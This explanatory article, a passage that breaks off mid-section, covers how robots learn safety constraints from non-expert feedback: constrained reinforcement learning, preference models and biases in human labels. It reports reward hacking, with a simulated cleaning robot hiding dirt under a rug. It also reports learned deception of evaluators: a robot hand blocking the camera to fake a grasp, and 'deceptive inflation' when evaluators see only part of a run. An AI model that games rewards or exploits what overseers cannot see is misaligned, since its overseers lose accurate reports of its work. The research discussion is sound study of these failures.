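# Learning safe robot behaviour from the feedback of non-expert users

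## Why a learning robot needs people to tell it what is unsafe

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a task by trial and error, using a number that measures how well it is doing. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the machine may do to raise that number. In robotics, many of these limits concern people: how near an arm may come to someone's face, how fast it may move, how it should hold a hot drink. Engineers can specify some of these limits in advance. Others depend on the person, the object and the room, so the robot has to infer them from the people around it, most of whom have no training in robotics.

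Suppose a household robot sets down a cup of coffee beside a person who is reaching for a book. The scene resembles a user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where people taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The task is easy to score, because the cup either ends up on the table or doesn't. It is harder to judge whether the robot came too close or tilted the cup too much. *One Soy Latte for Daniel* (2024) describes a robot waiter designed to stop at arm's length, close enough for customers to take their orders without feeling uncomfortable. But an arm's length is a different distance for a child than for a tall adult, and the same paper cites research in which people found a robot that came straight at them uncomfortable, even threatening, and preferred one that approached from the side. So a distance in centimetres would not be enough to define "too close", even for one person.

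How far a robot can safely tilt an object also depends on the situation. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) used a limit of 30 degrees for a robot arm carrying a cup, which is reasonable for a half-full cup but probably too generous for a full one. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) used a program that restricted the arm's rotation when it held a cup of water and lifted the restriction when it held a dry sponge. Such a rule covers many cases, but it doesn't account for a user whose hands shake, or one who was scalded last week and now wants the cup set down at the far end of the table.

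### Learning by trial and error

At each time step, the robot observes a state (for example, the angles of its joints and the positions of the cup and the person's hand) and takes an action, such as a command to its motors. It then receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one full run of the task, and a segment is any continuous part of a trajectory. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the total reward of a trajectory, averaged over many runs.

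The method suits problems in which the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) uses the example of chess, where anyone can recognise a win but few people can say how to get one. The coffee task fits this description only partly, because it is obvious where the cup should end up but not what the robot must avoid on the way, and anything the reward leaves out has no influence on training.

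A toy experiment shows the consequence. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and rewarded it according to a cheap sensor's count of the cells that looked clean. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it. After training on this reward alone, the robot covered two patches of dirt, delivered none to the bin, and scored 23. A policy that Osei wrote to cheat scored 24. Osei then added penalties for covering dirt and for ending a run still carrying dirt. The robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four patches to the bin, while its score stayed at 23.

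No person gave feedback in this experiment, and Osei trained and tested the robot on a single layout. More importantly, Osei could write the penalties by hand because the environment had two known ways to cheat, and nobody has a list of the ways a robot could cheat in a living room.

A robot cannot be left to find the dangers by itself. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, note that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. If the robot is handling a cup of hot coffee, even one such trial could burn someone, so somebody who already understands the danger has to tell the robot about it.

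### Reward, cost and threshold

The usual way to write the problem down is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier.) Beside the reward r it has a cost c, a separate number that measures unsafe behaviour, and a threshold d, the highest expected total cost that a policy may incur. The robot looks for the policy that solves

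maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, the sum Σ runs over the steps of a trajectory, and E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In most of the literature, an engineer supplies c and d. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) treat both as unknown and learn them from people. The coffee robot also has to learn both from people.

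Suppose the cost is 1 for every second that the gripper is within 20 centimetres of the person's hand, with no discounting. A threshold of 1 then allows an average of one such second per delivery. This is a soft constraint, since it permits some time near the hand, and the policy may distribute that time unevenly across deliveries. If nine deliveries out of ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is exactly 1 and the policy is within its limit, even though the gripper hovered at the person's hand for ten seconds in one delivery. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which deals with language models, calls this pitfall "safety compensation".

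A hard constraint must hold at every step. For a robot, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example that the distance to the nearest obstacle must never fall below a safety margin, even during learning. An intermediate form of constraint might allow the total cost to exceed some level in at most 1% of runs. Another, described in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), requires the total cost to stay under the threshold with probability 1, which still allows each run some cost but forbids any run to exceed the threshold.

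Hard limits seem suited to anything near a human body, but they are much harder to learn than soft ones because the policy has to stay inside the safe region at every step, whatever random events occur. Designers therefore often resort to a separate filter that blocks dangerous actions. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that designers usually set the threshold for a soft limit above zero, which permits some harm on average and so cannot express "never", and that finding a good threshold takes a lot of tuning. The coffee robot could sensibly have a hard limit on touching the person with a hot cup and a soft one on coming uncomfortably near.

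The tuning is easier if the cost has a plain meaning. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) restricts the cost to 1 when some behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. After rescaling, the threshold is the share of time that the robot may spend on that behaviour. A person without any mathematics can understand and dispute a limit such as "within 20 centimetres of my hand no more than 1% of the time".

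### Why the cost is separate from the reward

Many engineers do without the second number and instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. The size of the penalty determines how much success can make up for a given harm, and it is easy to get wrong.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for a clean delivery, 0 for staying where it is, and −20 for a run in which it bumps the person. Attempting the delivery then has a higher expected reward than staying put whenever the chance of a bump is below one in three. To lower that threshold to 1%, the engineer has to set the reward for a bump to −990. If someone later raises the reward for a delivery to 100 because the robot has become too hesitant, the threshold rises to about one in eleven. An explicit 1% limit on the chance of a bump would not change with the delivery reward.

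Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this kind of arithmetic on published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compute the total for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. They also calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average before each function scored driving above staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.) The study had no participants; Knox and colleagues presumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would rather leave the car parked. The result shows how badly experts can misjudge penalties, but it is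 not evidence against using them, since heavier penalties would have corrected each of these functions. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error.

Choosing penalty weights by trial and error begins to fail when a robot must obey several limits at once. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, keeping off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each rule, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the first rule alone, every weight produced a policy that obeyed it, and many of those policies also did the task well. With two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that obeyed both and did the task well. With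 all three, none of the 343 combinations did. A program measured compliance throughout. The study covered one task and a coarse grid of weights, so a finer search might have found a combination that worked. But each combination required a full training run, and 343 runs would be impractical on a real robot.

A penalty that is too small leaves the hazard in place, while one that is too large can keep the robot from exploring enough to learn the task, according to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020). *CSPO* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the penalty is hard to set. If it grows smoothly with the amount by which total cost exceeds the threshold, it generally reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Large weights, however, make training noisy and the resulting behaviour overcautious.

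*ROSARL* (2023), however, argues that designers should aim for a better reward instead of adding a second signal and changing the learning objective. Its method computes the penalty from the task, with a proof that the resulting behaviour minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Engineers would no longer have to guess the weights, but someone would still have to decide which states are unsafe, which is the hard part for a judgement like "too close".

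There are two more reasons to learn safety limits separately from the task when the information comes from people. First, the same limit often applies to other tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, observe that a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A constraint learned once can in principle be used for both. Second, people seem to judge more consistently when they judge one thing at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers rating a language model's answers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, and 61.65% when they gave a single overall judgement. The gap is modest and they were judging text, not robot motion, but a person watching a robot make a fast delivery that passes close to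 someone's elbow also has to weigh helpfulness against safety.

### What a choice reveals

People are poor at rating behaviour numerically. Someone asked to rate how unsafe a delivery was from 0 to 10 will give different answers on different days. Knox and colleagues remark that it is sometimes easy to say which of two deliveries was worse, and a robot can infer a cost function from enough of these choices.

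To do so it needs an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. Let C(A) and C(B) be the total costs of two trajectories. The probability that a person who compares them for safety prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (C(B) − C(A))))

The parameter β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory, and as β grows they choose the one with the lower cost almost every time. Suppose delivery A has a total cost of 2 and delivery B a total cost of 3. With β = 1 the exponent is −1, and the formula predicts that the person chooses A 73% of the time. With β = 0.2 this falls to 55% for the same two deliveries.

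The robot learns the cost function by using the formula in reverse. It starts with a guess, computes how probable that guess makes the choices people made, and adjusts the guess to make those choices more probable. If people prefer A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best fit makes β times the cost difference about 1. β and the cost difference can't be determined separately from these choices, because different pairs of values can give the same product. For example, a consistent person (β = 1) who sees a small difference, 2 against 3, would choose A 73% of the time, and so would an erratic person (β = 0.2) who sees a large difference, 2 against 7.

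A second ambiguity matters more for safety. If 5 is added to both costs, A costs 7 and B costs 8, but the difference is still 1, so the model still gives 73% at β = 1 and 55% at β = 0.2. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Yet if the threshold is 5, both deliveries are acceptable at the original costs and neither is at the higher ones. (A constant added to the cost of every step also cancels if the two trajectories have equal length.) Li and colleagues make the general point that the model captures the order of trajectories, whereas a limit on expected cost requires absolute values.

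Comparisons alone therefore cannot fix the threshold, and the robot needs some feedback that refers to the limit itself. The simplest is a label, "safe" or "unsafe", on a single trajectory. Li and colleagues treat such a label as a comparison between that trajectory and an imaginary one whose cost is exactly at the threshold. With a threshold of 5 and β = 1, a delivery of cost 3 would get the label "safe" 88% of the time and a delivery of cost 8 about 5% of the time. Shifting the costs now changes the predictions, unless the threshold shifts by the same amount. That exception is harmless because the same deliveries stay on the same side of the limit.

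### What non-experts know

A non-expert here is a person who gives feedback without training in robotics or machine learning. The 40 participants in *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) are typical of those in many studies. Researchers recruited them in the atrium of a university building, and in about 15 minutes each person used a game controller to make a robot arm pour a topping onto ice cream, then rated the result. Non-experts may also have other relevant knowledge, such as a nurse who has lifted patients for twenty years, or someone who has used a wheelchair since childhood and knows exactly how far they can lean.

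An engineer knows a robot arm's braking distance and grip force, but the person beside it knows whether they can pull back in time, what they are about to reach for and what frightens them. A designer would not guess some of this. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), a study of a robot arm that people direct with their eyes, one participant without prior experience worried about spilling the drink and dropping the cup if the task were real, but was reassured that the arm did not reach over the table's edge. Another remark from the study, that the robot is less intimidating once you know where it will stop, describes a feeling that no sensor on the arm measures.

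People may also keep such knowledge to themselves unless they have a way to volunteer it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found in an experiment with human co-workers that the feedback they volunteered was more informative about how safe they felt than the feedback the system requested, even though there was less of it. Their answers to the system's requests were mostly positive, even from people who had a poor impression of the robot's safety.

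People also differ in what they will tolerate. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes a case in which all users share one cost function but each has their own threshold. Two people may agree on which of two deliveries came closer to the hand but disagree on whether either was too close.

A non-expert can pass this knowledge to a robot in several ways:

- labels, which mark a trajectory or a single state as safe or unsafe;
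- comparisons between two trajectories;
- demonstrations, in which the person performs the task or guides the robot through it;
- stops and takeovers, when the person halts the robot or assumes control;
- physical corrections, such as a push on the arm as it moves;
- stated reasons and spoken instructions.

Gu and colleagues place this exchange in a framework with three stages. In the first, safe exploration, the robot learns about new surroundings without doing damage. In the second, safety value alignment, it must match its behaviour to what the people around it intend and consider safe. The third is safe collaboration on shared goals. They compare the robot to an infant, who learns to walk while its parents watch, then learns values from teachers, and only later works with others. At every stage, they want the robot to ask questions and explain its decisions as well as receive instructions.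 The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

The stage that matters for the coffee robot is safety value alignment. Gu and colleagues point out that a program can detect some dangers without human judgement, such as a collision between cars or a broken robot arm. But current methods depend on people to provide the training signal for questions such as whether a self-driving car should cut into a queue to save time. These methods also assume that those people understand the dangers. Gu and colleagues warn that researchers often overlook that people may give wrong safety signals, either by mistake or, in the extreme case, to mislead the robot. If a person labels a near miss as safe, which is called a missed danger, the robot learns too loose a limit. A person can also raise a false alarm by labelling a harmless delivery as unsafe, which makes the limit too tight, so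 the robot may never deliver the coffee.

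## How feedback from non-experts misleads a robot

The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which are most common when two costs are close. People also make systematic mistakes. They misjudge how quickly an arm can stop, expect it to be more skilful than it is, or grade it more strictly in its fourth week than in its first. A robot that treats these mistakes as random noise learns them along with the person's wishes.

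### Random slips and shared mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people watch the same clip of a robot arm carrying a cup towards someone's hand at 1 metre per second. The clip ends with the gripper 15 centimetres from the hand and still moving at that speed. The arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), and the correct label is "unsafe".

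Suppose 1,000 people all know that the correct answer is "unsafe", but each independently presses the wrong button 20% of the time. About 800 will answer "unsafe" and 200 "safe", give or take 13. For the majority to be wrong, at least 500 people would have to press the wrong button, and the chance of that is below one in 10⁹⁰. Even with only eleven people, the majority would be wrong about 1.2% of the time.

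Now suppose that 1,000 people make no careless mistakes but all believe that the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared. They think it needs 10 centimetres to stop and has 5 to spare, so they all answer "safe". If they saw clips that end at other distances, they would call any distance above 10 centimetres safe and miss the danger in every clip that ends between 10 and 25 centimetres. If they all believed the brakes were weaker than they are, they would instead raise false alarms about some clips that end beyond 25 centimetres.

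More data helps with the slips and does nothing for the belief. Let b be the error that everyone shares and σ the spread of individual errors around it. The average of n independent estimates then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. If people's estimates of the stopping distance scatter by 20 centimetres with no shared error, one person is typically off by 20 centimetres and the average of 1,000 people by 0.6. Add a shared error of 15 centimetres, and one person is typically off by 25 centimetres and the average of 1,000 people by 15. Recruiting another 9,000 from the same population would only make the robot more confident of the wrong distance.

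Random slips can do harm in a home, though, where the robot may have only one user, who labels each delivery once. If 10 deliveries in 1,000 are dangerous and the user errs 20% of the time, the user will on average miss 2 dangers and raise 198 false alarms. Of the 206 deliveries labelled "unsafe", only 8 would be dangerous. So where danger is rare, random slips mostly make a robot too cautious, although the two missed dangers may well matter more than the false alarms.

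### Wrong beliefs about how things move

Most methods for learning from feedback assume that the person predicts motion as accurately as the robot's own model does. If that is false, the robot can learn the wrong reward or cost. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, give the example of a false alarm, in which users avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous. The robot may conclude that they prefer long routes, and it would then apply that preference even on floors that nobody considers dangerous.

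Researchers had long assumed that false beliefs distort feedback in this way. Shaheen and colleagues tested this assumption in 2026 with a randomised trial of 211 people. Four in five were undergraduates, and about 71% had little familiarity with AI. The participants helped plan a route for a cartoon elf across a grid dotted with holes. Half, chosen at random, saw the ground drawn as dry grass, and the other half saw it drawn as ice. Each person then read a text, also randomly assigned, that described the ground either as stable, with safe edges around the holes, or as slippery and sloping towards them. The goal never changed, and participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn by watching whether it slipped.

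Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edges. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two paths, correcting a path by dragging points on it, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and forced it to replan. The researchers scored each person's feedback by how closely it matched the best paths for slippery ground as opposed to stable ground.

The texts shifted the ratings by 1.33 standard deviations among people who saw grass and by 0.92 among those who saw ice. A change of one standard deviation in the rating was associated with a shift in feedback of 0.45 standard deviations in the grass group and 0.36 in the ice group. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections or stops.

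Even among people who gave the same rating, those who had read the warning gave more cautious feedback than those who had read the reassurance, so the ratings did not account for the whole effect. Perhaps a single five-point question measured their beliefs too crudely. Some people may also have done what they thought was expected of them, although Shaheen and colleagues had tried to discourage this by wording the text as a description of the ground. The trial is good evidence that beliefs about motion change feedback. But the manipulation was drastic and the world was a grid without a robot in it, so we can't infer from the trial how large the effect would be for someone watching a real robot arm.

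Shaheen and colleagues doubt that people will correct their beliefs once they see the robot move, since a cautious user can keep stopping it before it does the thing that would prove them wrong. Overconfident users let the robot continue, so their beliefs do get tested, but possibly by an accident. In a home where the user has a stop button, mistaken beliefs that the robot is dangerous can therefore last longer than mistaken beliefs that it is safe.

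### Wrong beliefs about what the robot can do

A person can know exactly how slippery a floor is and still misjudge how well the robot will steer across it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A person who expects flawless driving will choose the cliff road, and will have missed a danger if the trained car drives less than flawlessly. Someone who expects a good car to drive badly will send it the long way unnecessarily.

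Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such expectations affect what people choose. They recruited 259 people through the website Prolific, most of whom had years of driving experience. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic rules and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other left more room for error.

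After attention checks and a random trim to equalise the groups, 138 people remained, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also included only answers given with extreme confidence, and the attention checks had removed more than 40% of participants. The results are enough to show that one short video can shift people's judgements, but a robotics company should not expect a large shift.

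Dandekar and colleagues used simulated feedback to test how such errors affect a robot. A program compared routes across a grid with a goal on one edge and a cliff near it, using a fixed estimate of how often the robot would act at random. This estimate could differ from the robot's actual rate. When the robot made no random moves, it scored 7.92 on average if the estimate was 0% and 3.47 if it was 50%. When half of its moves were random, it scored −7.36 with the correct estimate. With an estimate of 0%, it scored −8.45 because it had learned to walk along the cliff and often fell off. But when 10% of its moves were random, the robot scored higher with an estimate of 0% (3.11) than with the correct one (1.47).

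They also proved that if the person's estimate of the long-run value of one action is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected total reward, where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.9, an error of 1 lowers that reward by at most 10. The proof covers a simple case, with comparisons of single steps and no random slips. The practical lesson is that people should judge a clip by what the robot will be able to do after training, which is hard because even the engineers may not know what that will be.

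### What the person cannot see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early experiment in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people evaluating it. The engineers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

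A robot can learn to mislead people without planning to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns approval, and people approve of what looks right from where they sit. Suppose delivery A passes in front of a person at a moderate distance and has a penalty of 4, while delivery B brushes past behind the person's back and has a penalty of 9. The person can't see the close pass and judges B's penalty to be 1. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they choose B 95% of the time. With a full view, they would choose it less than 1% of the time. The robot therefore learns to pass behind people, and each further round of training makes it do so more reliably.

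Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mostly with software assistants in mind. They model a person who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by the total reward expected under that belief. Even with infinitely many comparisons, an ordinary learning method then recovers how good each trajectory looks to that person rather than its true reward. Because the person overrates some trajectories and underrates others, training favours policies that people overrate ("deceptive inflation") and policies that sacrifice some real performance to make a good impression ("overjustification").

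When users judge how safely a robot behaves around people, an overestimate is a missed danger and an underestimate is a false alarm. False alarms arise when a user assumes the worst about whatever they can't see. For example, a robot that carries coffee for a suspicious user might learn to move the cup in a wide, slow arc that keeps it in view, even when the direct route is just as safe.

Lang and colleagues show that telling the robot what the person could and could not see sometimes lets it recover the true reward up to a constant, and sometimes leaves an ambiguity that no amount of feedback can resolve. The robot must also know what the person believes about the hidden part. They tested the idea only in small simulations, with no human participants. A cruder remedy is to add a second camera angle so that the person can see what was hidden.

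### Feedback that changes as the robot does

Many people judge a learner's actions relative to its current ability rather than by a fixed standard. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presents evidence that the numerical ratings people give a learning machine depend on how it is currently behaving. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of the field, explains that people may praise a mediocre action early on and criticise the same action once the learner can do better.

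In the first week, the user of a coffee robot might say "good" when it stops 8 centimetres from their hand, because it bumped them the day before. In the fourth week, they might say "bad" when it stops at 20 centimetres, because it usually stops at 30. A robot that reads both ratings on one fixed scale will learn that a dangerous distance is acceptable and a safe one is not, and it can only reconcile the ratings by treating the user as erratic. Users also tend to give less praise once good behaviour becomes routine, and the robot may take their silence as a sign that it is getting worse.

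*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts two ways of interpreting such ratings. The TAMER algorithm treats a rating as a judgement of the action against a fixed ideal. COACH, which the 2017 paper introduced, treats it as a measure of how much better or worse the action is than what the robot's current policy would be expected to achieve. The 2017 paper also describes using COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. COACH fits the way people seem to rate, but it has a drawback for safety. Ratings relative to current behaviour show which way to improve but, like comparisons, don't establish whether the behaviour has reached an acceptable threshold.

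*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) found that failures also change how people teach. In this online study, 62 adults recruited through Prolific each watched six clips, about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two clips the arm added the right ingredient. In the others it missed a cup, poured from an empty one, dropped onion outside the bowl, or added dishwasher pods to the salad. Participants marked the part of the clip their feedback referred to. Then 32 of them had to choose between rating the robot good or bad and giving it an instruction such as "move to left", while the other 30 wrote whatever they liked.

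People marked shorter stretches when the robot had made a mistake. In the group with fixed options, the stretches got shorter as people rated the error as more severe (rank correlation −0.29). This group also tended to give instructions after errors and ratings after successes, and spent longer on the errors. The group that wrote freely wrote longer comments on errors, but their marked stretches shortened only slightly and the time they spent did not change significantly.

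These habits can mislead a robot that counts feedback naively. If it adds up the seconds marked "bad", a grave error that someone marks precisely will seem less serious than a vague irritation that lasts for the whole clip, and the robot will miss the danger. Participants also chose a plain "bad" more often for the dishwasher pods than for the other mistakes. One explained that the robot lacked a concept, which is hard to teach through movements. A robot that treats a plain rating as a sign of a minor fault would therefore underestimate a serious one.

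Some people were also kind to the arm. When it failed to grasp the tomatoes, one wrote "you'll get it next time", which a program that scores the tone of comments might record as approval. The clips were recordings and the arm never learned anything, so the study can't show how these habits develop over weeks with a robot that responds.

### Total so far, or departure from the best

Even someone with accurate beliefs and a full view can mean different things by "I prefer this one". In most methods a preference refers to the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. In 2022, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward obtainable from state s onwards. If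 actions have predictable results, then for a segment that begins in s₀ and ends in s₁,

partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

regret = V*(s₀) − [ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(s₁) ]

Partial return adds up the rewards within a clip, while regret also accounts for the best outcomes possible from the clip's start and end. One published example compares two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a crash is about to happen when the clip begins, and the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape has −1, and everything else has 0. The first clip has a partial return of 0 because it ends before the crash. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, because the car was safe at the start and a crash was unavoidable by the end. The second has a partial return of −1 and a regret of −1 − (−1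 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best result still possible. Under a logistic preference model with β = 1, a person who judges by partial return prefers the drive towards the wall 73% of the time, while a person who judges by regret practically never does.

When outcomes depend on chance, the full version of regret compares expected results at each step, so a reckless move that happens to turn out well still counts as a mistake. But if an arm swings a hot cup past someone's face without touching them, the swing is acceptable under partial return because it caused no harm within the clip.

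Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers first learned the rewards and penalties of a delivery game on a grid, then compared pairs of short routes. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a worker actually made, so neither formula predicted individual choices well. When preferences were few, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With many preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving.

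If the robot misjudges whether people are rating outcomes or decisions, the resulting error depends on which one it wrongly assumes. Suppose people judge only what happened in the clip, but the robot assumes they are judging decisions. If they prefer a car that is driving at a wall but has not crashed yet, the robot concludes that driving at the wall was a sound decision and misses the danger.

The reverse case is more common, since most methods assume partial return, but it is milder. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the robot then learns a score for how good each decision was and treats it as a reward. If it learns the score perfectly, the same policies remain optimal. Treating the score as a reward changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated feedback.

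Those 75 runs still show how a constant added to the reward of every step can mislead a robot. The constant cancels out of comparisons, as it does with costs, but it can determine whether finishing the task is the robot's best option. Suppose each step should have a reward of −1, so that the robot hurries to its goal, but the learned value is +1. The robot now does best by never arriving. A coffee robot might circle the table with a hot cup. An error in the other direction gives the robot too much incentive to end the task by any means. As the researchers had predicted, the direction of the difference in 73 of the 75 runs depended on whether the robot could collect a positive total reward by going round in a loop. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task reduced the bias but did not remove it. A designer cannot know beforehand which way the bias will go, so this mistake has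 no fixed tendency towards missed dangers or false alarms.

The regret model also requires knowledge that non-experts may lack. It assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which the 2022 paper acknowledges becomes less true as their expertise falls. Someone who wrongly thinks the arm can stop in 10 centimetres will use that distance to compute V* and find no regret in a dangerous approach.

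### Changing the people instead of the model

When the formula does not match how people give feedback, they may be able to learn to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using grid games like the delivery task.

In the first experiment, two groups of 39 and 43 people saw either the partial return or the regret of each segment displayed beside it. Their choices agreed with the number they saw significantly more often than the choices of 42 people who saw neither. This shows only that people's choices can be influenced. It isn't a practical way to collect feedback, because anyone who could display the true regret would not need to ask people for their preferences.

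Training is more practical. Groups of ten learned to calculate either partial return or regret and practised using it. In the game they had trained on, both groups' choices then fitted the model they had been taught better than an untrained group's did. Other groups of ten trained on one game and gave their preferences in another. Training in partial return still improved the fit, but training in regret made no measurable difference. The researchers suspect that computing regret tired people out, and they note that untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well. Rewording the question had smaller and less consistent effects.

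A better fit did not guarantee a better robot either. People trained in partial return on the original game followed it faithfully, but the reward learned from their answers was still poor. The researchers attribute this to what partial return leaves undetermined. They suggest asking for both kinds of judgement, because each provides information the other lacks. Judgements based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing one, while those based on regret show that buying the ticket was unwise. After a near miss, a robot could ask whether anything bad happened and, separately, whether the move was a good idea.

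None of this training corrects a false belief about the world. To correct such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the robot's known limitations before they start and showing them its latest behaviour at intervals while it learns. Their experiment and the elf trial give some reason to think this could help, since a video or a few lines of text changed what people chose. But the same tools can mislead people just as effectively. A manufacturer that opens every session with a video of flawless deliveries may lead users to miss dangers.

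Asking only experts would not avoid all these problems, although experts have an advantage when the error concerns brakes or motors. In the driving study, most of the participants who were swayed by a single video were experienced drivers. The study did not compare them with novices, so experience may have reduced the effect, but it did not eliminate it. Engineers have also made worse mistakes when writing reward functions for self-driving cars, some of which favoured a crash over staying parked. And an engineer who watches through one camera, like any other viewer, cannot see what happens behind the gripper.

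Given these kinds of error, it is better for the robot to calculate its own stopping distance from its speed and brakes than for users to guess it from a clip. But only a person with a burned hand can say whether 30 centimetres is close enough to frighten them, and they will judge this better if the screen shows where the arm would stop.

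## Learning a cost from safety labels and comparisons

A person who calls a delivery unsafe is usually judging the whole delivery. Suppose it lasted 50 seconds and the robot chose an action ten times a second. The label "unsafe" then covers 500 actions, of which perhaps ten brought the gripper too close to the person's hand. To avoid repeating the mistake, the robot has to work out which ten. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

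People could solve the problem by labelling every action separately, but few would label 500 actions per delivery. The robot can instead compare many runs. It lifts the cup off the counter in both safe and unsafe runs, but it brings the gripper within 5 centimetres of a hand only in unsafe ones. With enough runs of both kinds, it can pick out the moments that tend to go with the label "unsafe".

### From the label on a run to the cost of a moment

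Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, turned this idea into a method called RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). They assume that every action in every state is either safe (cost 0) or unsafe (cost 1), and that the designer already knows the threshold. An evaluator watches a whole trajectory, then labels it segment by segment, calling a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to count the unsafe steps or use their own idea of an unsafe segment.

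Let p(s, a) be the robot's estimate of the probability that action a is safe in state s. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so for a segment of k steps

P(segment is safe) = p(s₁, a₁) × p(s₂, a₂) × … × p(sₖ, aₖ)

Three steps with estimates of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2 give a probability of about 0.2. The robot could then learn as it does from comparisons, by adjusting its estimates so that people's labels become more probable.

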